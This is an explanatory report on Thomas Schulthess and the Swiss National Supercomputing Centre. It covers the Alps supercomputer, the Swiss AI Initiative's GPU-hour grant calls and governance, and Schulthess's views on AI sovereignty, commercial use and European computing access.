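# Thomas Schulthess, CSCS and the Swiss AI Initiative

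## What are CSCS, Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative, and what is Schulthess's part?

The Swiss AI Initiative is a research programme in which Swiss universities build large AI models and publish them openly. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne, launched it in December 2023. The initiative uses Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano, for its computing. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), a unit of ETH Zurich, designed Alps with its suppliers and operates it. Thomas Schulthess has directed CSCS since 2008. He is also a professor of computational physics at ETH Zurich and studies magnetic materials.

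### Schulthess and his centre

Schulthess was born in Kathmandu, studied physics at ETH Zurich and took his doctorate there in 1994 with a thesis that combined laboratory experiments and supercomputer simulations. He then moved to the United States, where he worked at the Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge national laboratories, according to the Doron Prize's *Professor Thomas Schulthess*. When CSCS announced his appointment, it said he had spent twelve years at Oak Ridge. From 2002 he led a 30-person computational materials science group there. His Oak Ridge teams won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievements in high-performance computing, in 2008 and 2009. The CHPC Conference's *Prof Thomas Schulthess* credits them with scientific programs that sustained a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second.

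Schulthess took over as director of CSCS on 1 October 2008. The centre dates from 1991 and had about 40 employees when he arrived. ETH Zurich had brought in an acting director after what CSCS called "a case of personnel unrest". By January 2025 the staff had grown to 130, according to deputy director VandeVondele's talk to visitors, *The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS)*. Schulthess was still director on 1 June 2026, when the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche interviewed him for *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026).

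Since before the AI boom, CSCS has run the computers for MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, although most weather services run their own. It also turned early to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel and later became the standard hardware for AI. According to the CHPC Conference, CSCS's previous flagship, Piz Daint, went into service in 2013 as the first GPU supercomputer in regular production in Europe.

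### How Alps came about

In Computer Weekly's *The story behind Alps, Europe's second largest computer*, Schulthess traces Alps to a 2015 peer review of CSCS. He said the reviewers praised Piz Daint but wanted CSCS to deal with large data and complicated scientific workflows. While looking for options, CSCS found that the American manufacturer Cray was moving towards a "cloud-native" design, in which many small, separately replaceable services manage the machine. CSCS chose this design around 2018 to 2019 and put the contract out to tender. Cray won it, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray in 2019. Schulthess conceded that the approach proved "much more difficult than anybody predicted".

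Two cases set the specifications, and neither was AI. *Using Acceleration as a Service (XaaS)* (Bianco, Hoefler and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a talk that Schulthess gave in September 2025, identifies them as the data problem of the climate and weather community and the needs of the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a national laboratory with large X-ray, neutron and muon facilities. PSI had to be able to run its own user programme on somebody else's machine.

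AI was part of the plan well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In April 2021, CSCS, HPE and Nvidia announced Alps, which they expected to be the world's most powerful "AI-capable" supercomputer (CSCS, 2021). They projected that it could train GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, in two days. Alps did not yet exist, and the release also introduced Nvidia's new Grace processor. In his statement for the release, Schulthess focused on the change from buying a computer to building a "service-oriented research infrastructure", with AI and classic supercomputing in one system.

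In his part of the January 2025 presentation, Schulthess dated the order for Alps to 2020 and argued that the machine would have cost far more if ordered later. CSCS installed the first cabinets in October 2020, with 1,024 nodes (individual computers within the larger machine) that used ordinary AMD processors. The partners had planned the main part for 2023, but the first of its Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a processor and a GPU, reached Lugano on 24 January 2024 and the last on 5 June. CSCS accepted the system in July, and ETH Zurich inaugurated it on 14 September 2024.

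### Size and rank

The GH200 part of Alps has 2,688 nodes with four chips each, or 10,752 chips. Schulthess's slides give a power envelope of 10 megawatts. The measured draw during the standard benchmark was lower, at 7,124 kilowatts, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Alps also has the older AMD nodes and three smaller groups with other GPUs, which CSCS's *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs* lists in full.

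Alps ranked seventh in November 2024 on TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and eighth a year later. It was tenth in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and still tenth in November 2026, according to Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026). Its score stayed at 434.9 petaflops throughout, but other machines overtook it. The leader, the Chinese system LineShine, now scores about five times as much.

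The ranking is a poor guide to where Alps stands in AI. TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large system of linear equations at high numerical precision. AI training mostly uses low precision, for which CSCS quotes 10 exaflops, more than twenty times the benchmark figure. Much of the new hardware also never enters the list. According to Inside IT, the list's compilers explain that investment now goes largely into "AI factories" and less into traditional supercomputers. Alps is tenth among the listed machines, so it probably ranks lower among all AI systems.

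CSCS expects to start up a successor to Alps in 2030 or 2031 and to use about 60 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from 2029, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AIL perde il contratto per alimentare i supercomputer del Centro di calcolo* (2026). The 2021 supply contract assumed half that amount.

### One machine, many clusters

On a conventional supercomputer, the manufacturer delivers hardware and software as a single package that all research groups must use. An update replaces compilers and libraries together, so users must rebuild and recheck their programs, and it stops the whole machine for hours or days. Martinasso, Klein and Schulthess (2025) describe CSCS's alternative in *Alps, a versatile research infrastructure*.

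Every node and storage system in Alps is a separate endpoint on one fast network. To make a cluster, engineers attach a common label to a group of nodes and start them with a system image that holds little beyond the operating system's core and the hardware drivers. Where a user needs isolation, the network switches keep the group's traffic apart from the rest. A text file of about 100 lines then lists the services the group needs and their version numbers. There are typically 10 to 20 services, such as the job scheduler or access to storage, and automatic procedures install them.

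CSCS calls the result a vCluster, short for versatile software-defined cluster. It looks to users like a dedicated supercomputer. Engineers change a vCluster by editing the text file, having the edit reviewed and testing it on a small temporary copy before deploying it. They never alter a running vCluster by hand. Commercial cloud providers usually divide their hardware by virtualisation, in which software imitates a separate computer for each customer. CSCS avoids virtualisation because it reduces speed.

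The ETH Zurich writer of Netzwoche's *Mehr als ein Supercomputer* (2026) compares the older kind of machine to a single runway on which research groups waited for a landing slot, and Alps to an airport with several runways and many terminals. In 2025 Martinasso and colleagues described these main platforms, each made up of one or more vClusters:

| Platform | Purpose | Approximate size | Who runs what |
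|---|---|---|---|
| MeteoSwiss | National weather forecasts | 100 nodes with Nvidia A100 GPUs | MeteoSwiss manages the forecasting services; CSCS guarantees availability |
| PSI (Merlin7) | Data from PSI's research facilities | Pilot platform | PSI controls its nodes, down to rebooting them |
| User Lab | General science, by competitive proposal | 600 GH200 nodes, plus AMD nodes | CSCS |
| Swiss AI | Training of large AI models | 1,300 GH200 nodes | The Swiss AI Initiative |
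| EXCLAIM | Climate simulation at kilometre scale | 500 GH200 nodes | CSCS hosts; researchers build their own model versions |

The AI platform thus held nearly half of the GH200 nodes, more than twice as many as the User Lab, the direct successor to Piz Daint. The split between platforms can change, and Schulthess's slides present this "elasticity" as a merit of the design, with prioritising AI work as the example.

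The flexibility requires more work from staff. CSCS reorganised its roughly 100 engineers into 11 teams, and system administrators had to learn to work like software developers, which Martinasso and colleagues admit was hard for many of them. Small vClusters for a single community can be expensive to maintain. The designers reported these findings themselves after little more than a year of operation, and their paper does not compare costs with those of a conventional machine.

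A new supercomputer normally fills up gradually and reaches full use around the middle of its life. Schulthess told Netzwoche that Alps was full practically from the first day, which he attributed to the AI wave and especially to the training of Apertus, the initiative's language model. When a machine is full, computing time used for AI is unavailable to other researchers, such as climate scientists and chemists.

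### The launch of December 2023

ETH Zurich and EPFL announced the initiative on 4 December 2023. Bianco and colleagues date the start of work to August, and more than 75 professors had signed up by December. Swissinfo attributed the announcement to the two universities, but a week later the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), whose AI institute IDSIA takes part, named CSCS as a third founder in *The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence participates in the Swiss AI* (2023). CSCS belongs to ETH Zurich, so the difference is small.

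The joint release, EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, sets out the official aims. The partners wanted to train new large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and to build foundation models for fields such as medicine, robotics and climate science. (A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted by others to many tasks.) Companies and public administrations were to benefit from the results, and a support programme for start-ups was to follow.

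In the release, Jan Hesthaven, then provost of EPFL, argued for transparency and open source: "Everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained", on what data, and how they arrive at results. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, stressed digital sovereignty. He wanted science to take the lead in AI "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations", and saw this as the only way to guarantee independent research. Gerd Niehage, chief technology officer of the telecommunications company Swisscom, welcomed the initiative as a building block for Switzerland's digital future.

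Schulthess is not among them. USI likewise quoted only its own institute's director, Andrea Rizzoli, who argued that public research had to catch up with private companies that disclose little about their data and algorithms. No statement by Schulthess from the launch is known, so the aims of December 2023 should be credited to the universities' leaders. The inauguration of Alps nine months later followed a similar pattern. In ETH Zurich's *New research infrastructure* (2024), Wolfrum and Andreas Krause, the head of the ETH AI Center, spoke about artificial intelligence, while Schulthess spoke about vClusters, the needs of user communities and confidentiality.

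The initiative's most concrete promise at its launch was to use ten million GPU hours on Alps over the following twelve months. A GPU hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, so this equals a single GPU running for more than 1,100 years. Alps's 10,752 chips provide about 94 million GPU hours if they run all year, so the promise came to roughly a tenth of the machine's annual capacity.

The timetable was the weaker part. EPFL and ETH Zurich expected Alps to go live in February 2024, but CSCS accepted the GH200 system only in July, so the complete machine was available for about five of the promised twelve months. EPFL has since written in *Swiss AI Initiative* that the programme started with an investment of more than ten million GPU hours. This confirms the amount, but not that researchers used it within the year.

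### The national institute and the money

The initiative began as a joint programme without its own institute. On 3 October 2024, ETH Zurich and EPFL announced one, the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), and tasked it with developing the first Swiss AI language model, according to The Swiss Times' *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute* (2024). In the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, Pierre Dillenbourg, EPFL's vice president for academic affairs, justified the institute by pointing to the number of researchers across the country who would have to work together.

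SNAI now operates the Swiss AI Initiative and builds on the existing AI centres of the two universities. According to EPFL, the initiative involves more than 800 researchers at over ten academic institutions, including 70 professors who focus on AI. Researchers develop models for particular fields in five lines of work, and in another five they work on the foundations of large models, including their trustworthiness and efficiency.

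The money comes mainly from the federal government. The ETH Domain, the federally funded group of ETH Zurich, EPFL and four national research institutes, pays for Alps as a research infrastructure. MeteoSwiss pays for its own part, and Schulthess told Computer Weekly that third parties contribute around 20 per cent of the funding. The initiative receives a separate CHF 20 million from the ETH Domain, along with further commitments of computing time, industry partnerships and donations. EPFL also mentions an investment of 20 million in connection with the founding of SNAI. This is probably the same sum, but the wording is ambiguous and it could be a second one.

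The initiative manages its own machine-learning platform on Alps, and CSCS supplies the hardware, the network and the engineers who keep them running. Schulthess sees CSCS as more than a supplier of infrastructure. In a June 2026 interview with Netzwoche, he described Apertus as a model that "we" develop, within the initiative and in close cooperation with the AI centres in Zurich and Lausanne.

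## How are GPU hours on Alps granted to AI projects?

ETH Zurich and EPFL jointly decide which AI projects receive computing time from the Swiss AI Initiative. CSCS runs Alps and checks whether large proposals are technically feasible, but it has no vote. Until September 2024, a small committee appointed the researchers who led the work. Since early 2025, researchers have competed for GPU hours in open calls.

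### Who decides

A Scientific Steering Committee oversees the Swiss AI Initiative, according to the initiative's *Leveraging the world's most AI-capable supercomputer*. The committee appoints the scientific leads of the research areas and decides on resources and strategic direction. ETH Zurich and EPFL have equal voting power. The four members are Andreas Krause and Ana Klimovic of the ETH AI Center, and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL. Joost VandeVondele, deputy director of CSCS, attends as an observer, and Schulthess is not listed in either role.

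CSCS therefore does not choose the AI projects, though it has some influence. Under the rules EPFL published for the August 2026 call, two CSCS reviewers assess the technical feasibility of each large proposal. They judge whether the project is ready to start, how efficiently its software runs, and whether the budget and timetable are justified. The rules do not specify whether a poor technical assessment is enough to reject a proposal.

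CSCS also provided the initiative's initial allocation of at least ten million GPU hours, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Large Project Call* (2026). The published rules explain how the initiative divides its hours among projects, but not who sets the initiative's total share of Alps, which matters more to the machine's other users.

### Phase 1: appointed leads

The first phase of the Swiss AI Initiative ran until September 2024 and had five applied areas, which the initiative calls "verticals": the sciences, health, education, sustainability and climate, and robotics combined with first-person vision. Two to four professors led each one. Gunnar Rätsch, Marcel Salathé and Jacques Fellay, for example, led health.

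The cross-cutting areas, or "horizontals", dealt with the models themselves. The initiative announced five of these but listed six:

- fundamentals of foundation models (Yang, He, Zdeborova and Flammarion)
- human-AI alignment, or making models act as people intend (Ash and Gulcehre)
- security, privacy and red teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (Troncoso and Tramèr)
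- large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text (Cotterell and Zamir)
- tools and infrastructure for scaling (Klimovic and Falsafi)
- advanced language models (Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag)

Three of the four voting members of the steering committee led areas whose resources the committee controlled. This gave outsiders little assurance that GPU hours went to the best ideas, though such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small country, where the people best able to judge large AI projects often run them. Later calls included external reviewers.

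### The spring 2025 call, step by step

The Swiss AI Initiative opened its first call for large grants on 28 February 2025. According to the *Call for Large Grants*, it planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours over the year, through this call and later ones. Each grant would last one year. The organisers expected typical requests to exceed 500,000 GPU hours but also accepted smaller ones.

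Applicants had until 24 March to submit a declaration of intent with a provisional title, keywords and the names of the team members. They could also use it to look for further partners. The full proposal was due a week later. Its research plan could be up to five pages long and had to cover the state of the field, the objectives, the expected results and their licences, the data and any ethical questions.

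Teams with large requests also had to include an appendix justifying the hours requested and reporting small-scale tests of their software on the GH200 nodes of Alps. A training program that runs well on a few chips can slow down badly on thousands, because the chips spend more time exchanging data.

International experts then reviewed the proposals, and a panel organised by SNAI assessed them. The call listed six criteria:

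- scientific excellence, as judged by the external reviewers
- the strength and complementarity of the team
- expected impact, including the value of the models and data that the team would release
- feasibility within one year
- fit with the scope of the call
- fit with the goals of the initiative

The call gave no weights for these criteria, contained no rule on conflicts of interest, and did not name the body that makes the final decision. The steering committee's authority over resources suggests that the committee makes it.

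Successful applicants could receive fewer hours than they requested, depending on the total demand from accepted projects. They were also expected to use two thirds of their hours in the first six months. For a grant of 500,000 GPU hours, this means running about 76 GPUs around the clock for the first six months and about 38 for the next six.

At the end, each team had to submit a report to the initiative. The organisers could also ask the team to document its training data in case of a later dispute over copyright or personal data.

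Open publication was a goal of the call but not a strict condition. A proposal had to match only "several" of the seven points in the call's scope, one of which was open science. The initiative might later ask a team to clarify "how or if results will be open sourced".

### Who could apply, and for what money

At least one scientific lead had to hold a permanent or tenure-track post in the ETH Domain. Researchers from cantonal universities, universities of applied sciences, companies and foreign institutions could join the team but could not lead a project without a partner from the ETH Domain. This requirement is one reason for the complaint that the initiative favours the ETH Domain.

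The rules for funding were stricter than those for computing time, which was by far the larger part of the offer. Only ETH Domain institutions could receive funds for staff, and applicants had to provide 50 per cent in matching funds. About CHF 2 million was available for 2025, with a limit of CHF 1 million per project. The initiative also offered 48 months of work by its own engineers, which required no matching funds.

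### How the rules changed by August 2026

The initiative has since held three more calls for large projects. According to EPFL, the August 2025 call kept the financial limits but no longer let companies request or use computing time, though they could still take part as partners.

The official website no longer shows the dates of the spring 2026 call. *Swiss AI Initiative Announces 3rd Large Project Call with 2026 Deadlines*, a copy on the aggregator Feedbagel, lists a deadline of 31 March 2026 and a July start for the projects. EPFL reports that the initiative granted 8.5 million GPU hours in this call.

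| Call | Proposals due | Required affiliation | Money for staff | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 31 March 2025 | One lead from the ETH Domain | Up to CHF 1 million per project | 10–20 million planned for all of 2025 |
| August 2025 | 8 September 2025 | ETH Domain, for applicants seeking funding | Up to CHF 1 million per project | Part of the 2025 total |
| Spring 2026 | 31 March 2026 (Feedbagel) | Not known | Not known | 8.5 million granted |
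| August 2026 | 14 September 2026 | Main applicant from any Swiss public research institution | None, or up to CHF 200,000 in exceptional cases | No result by late November 2026 |

The most important change is that, under EPFL's rules for the August 2026 call, the main applicant can come from any public university or research institution in Switzerland. Professors qualify, as do senior researchers with a doctorate and at least two years of research experience. A researcher at the University of Bern, for instance, no longer needs a partner from ETH Zurich or EPFL. EPFL's general page on the initiative still lists a participant from the ETH Domain as a requirement for large grants, but that passage refers to the hours for 2025 and is probably out of date.

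Swissnex's *Compute Grants & Collaboration Projects with the Swiss AI Initiative* says the initiative invites researchers "across Europe and beyond" to apply. For large projects, however, researchers outside Switzerland can join only as co-applicants with a Swiss lead.

The official sources also differ on money and dates. EPFL mentions only computing time, while the Swiss AI Initiative's submission site also allows up to CHF 200,000 for staff and research costs in exceptional cases. The site calls the round the "3rd Call" and sets the declaration of intent for 17 August 2026, a week earlier than EPFL does, so some of its text may be left over from the spring. Under either version, the maximum for staff has fallen by at least 80 per cent since 2025. The 2025 call was also inconsistent, giving both 30 April and 7 May as the decision date.

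### Small grants

Researchers can apply at any time for small grants of up to 32,000 GPU hours, and the initiative reviews these proposals monthly. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026) reserves the large call for projects above 500,000 hours, which leaves a wide gap between the two. EPFL says only that large requests "can exceed" 500,000 hours.

A small grant lasts six months and requires a two-page proposal, which other grantees review. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Swiss AI Members* asks project leads to review up to one proposal a month and warns that repeated refusals may count against their own future bids. This keeps the process quick and easy to run, but the reviewers draw on the same pool of hours as the applicants.

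### What the initiative has funded

The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* lists 17 funded projects and their academic leads, but not their GPU hours. The subjects include language models for less common languages, teaching, climate and weather, chemistry, surgery, quantum physics and tests of whether language models are safe and comply with regulation. Every project has at least one lead from ETH Zurich or EPFL. Many also have leads at other institutions, including MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto.

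Steering committee members are among the leads of five of the 17 projects. Jaggi is a lead on three, two of them with Bosselut, and Krause is a lead on two others. External review makes this less of a concern than in phase 1, but the published rules do not require committee members to withdraw from discussions of their own projects.

A Zurich team building a model to interpret three-dimensional medical scans received a grant of 500,000 GPU hours, according to DIZH's *TRUST-RAD new dataset for reliable AI assistance tools in radiology published* (2025). That equals about 57 GPUs running for a year.

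The list of members is longer than the list of projects because it also covers small grants. It has more than 110 names, including researchers at hospitals, MeteoSwiss and the company LatticeFlow AI. GGBA's *Western Switzerland steps up support for AI-driven innovation* reports that another company, Neurosoft Bioelectronics, received a computing grant. The current rules for large projects do not allow companies to use the hours themselves, so the grant may have come through the small-grant scheme or an academic partner.

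### How much of Alps this represents

Alps could provide at most about 94 million GPU hours a year (10,752 chips × 8,760 hours), though maintenance and breakdowns lower the real figure. The ten million hours of phase 1 equal 10.6 per cent of that maximum. The initiative's target of 10 to 20 million hours for each of 2025 and 2026 equals 11 to 21 per cent, and the 8.5 million hours granted in spring 2026 equal 9 per cent.

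The annual percentage understates the share of Alps that phase 1 required. To use ten million GPU hours between the acceptance of the GH200 system in July 2024 and the end of the phase in September, the initiative would have needed about 42 per cent of the machine.

The grants are also only part of the GPU time available to the initiative. Its platform of roughly 1,300 nodes can supply about 45 million GPU hours a year, more than twice the upper end of the target for the calls. EPFL says the calls are in addition to the initiative's "core research activities", and training Apertus alone occupied 4,096 GPUs, or 38 per cent of the GH200 chips on Alps. There is no public breakdown of the platform's hours between core research and grants.

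### The separate CSCS user programme

Researchers in all fields can also apply directly to CSCS. Its User Lab gives Swiss and international scientists free computing time, according to CSCS's *An engine for innovation and cutting-edge research in Switzerland* (2026). CSCS measures this time in node hours, and one node hour on the GH200 nodes equals four GPU hours.

| Scheme | Size in GPU hours | Who reviews |
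|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI, small | Up to 32,000 | Other grantees |
| Swiss AI, large | Above 500,000 | External experts; two CSCS reviewers for feasibility |
| CSCS, small | Up to 32,000 (8,000 node hours) | CSCS experts, on technical grounds only |
| CSCS, production | 40,000 to 1 million | CSCS, international reviewers and a scientific panel |
| CSCS, CHRONOS | 1 million or more | CSCS, three scientific reviewers and a panel |

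The upper limit for small projects is the same in both programmes, but CSCS reserves its small projects for Swiss users who have no other allocation at the centre, and it does not guarantee that hours will be available. For larger projects, the panel of scientists makes the final recommendation. Foreign researchers may lead a project if they work at an academic institution and can show that their programs use GPUs well.

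AI researchers cannot freely choose between the two programmes. CSCS accepts proposals for its machine-learning platform only if the Swiss AI Initiative does not cover them, and it rejects any that a team has already submitted to another computing programme. The initiative's calls leave a gap between 32,000 and 500,000 GPU hours. CSCS's production scheme starts at 40,000, so it covers most of that gap.

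The two programmes serve largely different fields. In 2025, the first full year of regular production on Alps, User Lab projects used 7.58 million node hours, according to CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025*. Physics accounted for 35 per cent of these hours, chemistry and materials science for 29 per cent, earth and environmental science for 19 per cent and computer science for 2 per cent.

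ETH Zurich, EPFL and Empa, which all belong to the ETH Domain, together used 54 per cent of the hours. So the ETH Domain is also the main user of the general programme, even though no rule in that programme favours it.

### A full machine and its other users

Alps was still full in June 2026, when Schulthess told Netzwoche that the machine could handle the load. CSCS can therefore give more nodes to one group only by taking them from another. His slides on this "elasticity" do not show how many nodes CSCS moved to AI work, for how long, or who approved the change.

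CSCS has also moved capacity to work outside the initiative. Schulthess's January 2025 slides show that a climate-modelling team used 1,936 GH200 nodes, 72 per cent of the total, for a run that contributed to a Gordon Bell Prize in 2024. AI is also used outside the initiative, including by some of the scientists who might lose computing time to AI projects. Schulthess told Netzwoche that he was pleasantly surprised by how quickly MeteoSwiss and other European weather services had adopted it.

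Other users did gain a much faster computer. In April 2024, CSCS expected Alps to deliver 10 to 15 times the performance of Piz Daint and urged scientists to propose problems that had been too large for the old machine (CSCS, 2024).

Two years later, an astrophysics team at the University of Basel won 150,000 node hours for 2026 under CHRONOS, according to sciCORE's *Community news* (2026). CSCS's *CHRONOS Tier-0 Projects* gives the minimum request as 250,000 node hours, so the team probably received no more than 60 per cent of what it requested.

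The case is consistent with a shortage, but it does not show that AI caused it. Strong competition from other physicists could have had the same effect. CSCS's figures for 2025 cover the hours User Lab projects used, but not the hours researchers requested or how long jobs waited. Those numbers would show how much access to computing time other sciences have lost to AI.

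## What does Schulthess say public AI computing is for, and where does he see its limits?

Schulthess treats public AI computing mainly as infrastructure for science. He wants Switzerland to keep control of the AI it relies on, but he rules out commercial work on Alps and expects the largest machines to be in northern Europe. He has set out these views in interviews and talks since 2024, some of them only as short points on slides, so his reasoning is not always clear.

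### Four dimensions of sovereignty

In *Sovereign AI and Data*, the slides for a conference talk in April 2026, Schulthess divided a country's control over its AI into four dimensions: infrastructure, data, models and operation. He defined each in one line and did not match them with Swiss examples, but Switzerland has at least one example of each.

Infrastructure sovereignty means controlling the data centres, hardware and software. Alps is an example. Schulthess told Netzwoche in June 2026 that one of two reasons for training Apertus on Alps was that it is by far the largest computing resource in Switzerland.

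Data sovereignty means that storage, processing and training comply with the law in force. According to Swisscom, the Apertus team used only publicly available data and took account of Swiss data protection and copyright law. If a website barred AI crawlers in January 2025, the team also removed its text from older collections. Bianco and colleagues report that this reduced the English data by about 10 per cent and the non-English data by about 5 per cent.

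Model sovereignty means developing and training "local" models. Apertus is again the main example. Its developers have since released a new version, which EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* presents as a step towards an open alternative to commercial systems.

Operational control means keeping the authority to run and govern AI systems. The Canton of Ticino is introducing its own translation system based on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The canton handles many sensitive documents in several languages, and with an in-house system it does not have to send them to an outside provider.

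### Sovereign but not autonomous

Netzwoche summarized Schulthess's position in the introduction to its interview, writing that one can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. This fits the four dimensions, which concern who decides and do not require a country to produce everything itself. For example, Swiss institutions decide what runs on Alps, but CSCS depends on Nvidia for the chips and on HPE for the network.

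Schulthess described one such dependence in his April 2026 talk. In 2020, Cray delivered the first version of its system management software, which starts, configures and monitors the nodes. It proved "monolithic and inflexible", and CSCS has been working around design flaws ever since. Schulthess also blamed his own centre for being slow to adopt the new way of working. HPE, which now owns Cray, still struggles to support the product.

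CSCS therefore plans to move Alps in 2027 to OpenCHAMI, an open-source replacement. CSCS founded the project with HPE, the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre, and the American institutions Los Alamos National Laboratory and NERSC, a computing centre in Berkeley. Dell joined as a second manufacturer in June 2025. Los Alamos is due to switch its systems in 2026.

Open software and two manufacturers would make it easier for CSCS to change supplier. CSCS would still rely on foreign partners to maintain the software and need chips from Nvidia or a competitor.

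### What Apertus and Alps are for

When the partners released Apertus on 2 September 2025, Schulthess called it a driver of innovation and a way to strengthen AI expertise in research, society and industry. He said it was "not a conventional case of technology transfer from research to product".

The Apertus partners gave the model away under a licence that permits commercial use, and published the training data and code with it. In conventional technology transfer, a university patents an invention and licenses it to a company, or researchers found a start-up to sell it. Companies can build products on Apertus, but they must supply their own servers and user interfaces. Swisscom, a partner of the initiative, offers the model to business customers on its own platform.

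Joshua Tan, who leads a project that gives the public access to such models, made a broader claim in the same release, comparing public AI to highways, water and electricity. Schulthess emphasizes research. In the slides for his September 2025 talk, he and his six co-authors describe Apertus as "an AI infrastructure for science" and aim to keep science at the forefront of AI research. This is close to CSCS's mission since 2015 of supporting world-class science in Switzerland.

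His most detailed example in April 2026 was weather forecasting. MeteoSwiss used a conventional simulation to reconstruct past weather over Switzerland, at a resolution of one kilometre and ten minutes, and then trained an AI model for the Swiss region. According to Schulthess, the AI forecasts are 24 hours ahead of pure simulation in skill, so a three-day AI forecast would be about as good as a two-day forecast from simulation alone. The slides do not give separate figures for rain, wind or temperature.

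The example also explains why he wants AI and simulation on one machine, since the simulation produced the data for the AI model. It supports public computing better than a general appeal to innovation does, because it has a public user and a result that forecasters can check every day. Schulthess has not proposed a comparable measure for Apertus.

### Why Alps takes no commercial work

Schulthess explained the ban on commercial activity to Computer Weekly. The interview probably took place between November 2024 and June 2025, because Alps ranked seventh in the world at the time and Dell had not yet joined OpenCHAMI.

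Schulthess argues that Alps is publicly funded, so even a partner that pays the full cost of its project benefits from a subsidy, and "subsidies don't scale". He did not elaborate, but he probably means that a commercial provider can pay for new hardware out of growing sales, whereas a subsidised centre with more customers needs more public money. Companies can still take part in research collaborations on Alps if they cover the costs.

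A newer project makes this limit less clear. In October 2025 Switzerland joined the European network of AI Factories, centres that give researchers and companies access to AI computing, according to GGBA's *Switzerland joins European AI Factory network with new "HEARTS" antenna* (2025). CSCS leads the Swiss branch, HEARTS, and says the project is meant to open Alps to universities, start-ups, small and medium-sized companies and the public sector.

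HEARTS is to run finished AI models for users and adapt existing models to their needs. Commercial cloud providers sell both services. According to CORDIS, the European Union's project database, CSCS will make the services a permanent part of its portfolio under a "hybrid business model", but the entry contains no explanation of the term. Schulthess's rule would allow start-ups to use Alps for research and development, but serving paying customers from it would be the subsidised commercial work he rejects. He has not publicly explained how the HEARTS services fit with this rule.

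### Large machines in northern Europe

Schulthess also sees a physical limit. He told the newspaper SonntagsZeitung that Switzerland would never operate data centres of several hundred megawatts, as Microsoft and Google do. He wanted to keep innovative pilot projects in Switzerland and add large-scale capacity abroad, so the headline of Swissinfo's English report, *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*, is misleading. The interview probably took place between mid-2024, when the last chips for Alps arrived, and July 2025.

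He recommended putting computing centres in Finland, Norway and Sweden, which have large hydroelectric plants far from cities. The plants already supply mines and paper mills, so a computing centre can use existing power lines. His model was LUMI, a supercomputer that a group of countries including Switzerland set up in a former Finnish paper factory. The building, power supply and cooling were already there, which kept costs down.

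In his half of the January 2025 presentation with VandeVondele, Schulthess put LUMI at about 20 megawatts, twice the power envelope of Alps, and wrote beside it "Scaling from 10s to 100s of MW". CSCS's plans for Lugano are consistent with his view, since the centre expects its electricity use there to average only about 7 megawatts from 2029.

The question is urgent because of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Bianco and colleagues estimated that it takes 99 per cent of the resources and warned in September 2025 that Alps would soon be too small for it. They expected to continue with Alps for "at least 1-2 more years", until at least 2026 or 2027. The successor to Alps is not due until 2030 or 2031. If both forecasts hold, Switzerland will for several years need a larger machine elsewhere to train a competitive successor to Apertus.

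### Swiss access to European machines

In the SonntagsZeitung interview, Schulthess complained that Switzerland could no longer play its full part in the LUMI supercomputer. LUMI belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body under EU law that buys supercomputers with European and national money. Switzerland was a member in 2019 and 2020 and helped buy LUMI, according to *Digital Europe Programme now open to Switzerland* (Bamert, 2025). In 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks with the EU on a framework agreement. Since then, Schulthess said, EuroHPC had been "badgering us".

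Switzerland kept some access to LUMI, which still lists it among the eleven countries in its consortium. In his half of the January 2025 presentation, VandeVondele reported that a Swiss astrophysics project had won 22 million GPU hours on LUMI, the largest allocation in Europe. That is more than twice the ten million GPU hours the Swiss AI Initiative started with, although the two machines use different GPUs.

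Relations between Switzerland and the EU have improved since the interview. On 31 March 2025 the European Commission cleared Swiss organisations to apply for EU funding in high-performance computing and AI, including EuroHPC's calls, until 2027. Cybersecurity and semiconductors remain closed to them, according to the *Digital Europe Programme* page of SERI, the Swiss state secretariat for research. Switzerland and the EU signed the full agreement on 10 November 2025 and backdated it to the start of that year, according to SERI's *Status update* (2025).

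Switzerland is nevertheless not a partner in LUMI-AI, the next large machine in Finland, which is due to replace LUMI eventually. Sigma2's *A new chapter with LUMI-AI* (2024) named the six partner countries in December 2024: Finland, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland. The list was the same when EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the purchase contract in August 2026. Switzerland may be absent because the partners formed their group three months before Brussels cleared the Swiss to apply.

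The LUMI-AI contract is worth EUR 387.8 million, and the machine should have ten times LUMI's AI capacity, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*. Norway is contributing EUR 20.4 million. Sigma2 calculates in *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) that Norway's share will exceed the whole of Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer. Olivia is much smaller than Alps, so Switzerland would have to pay much more than Norway for a share that could replace Alps.

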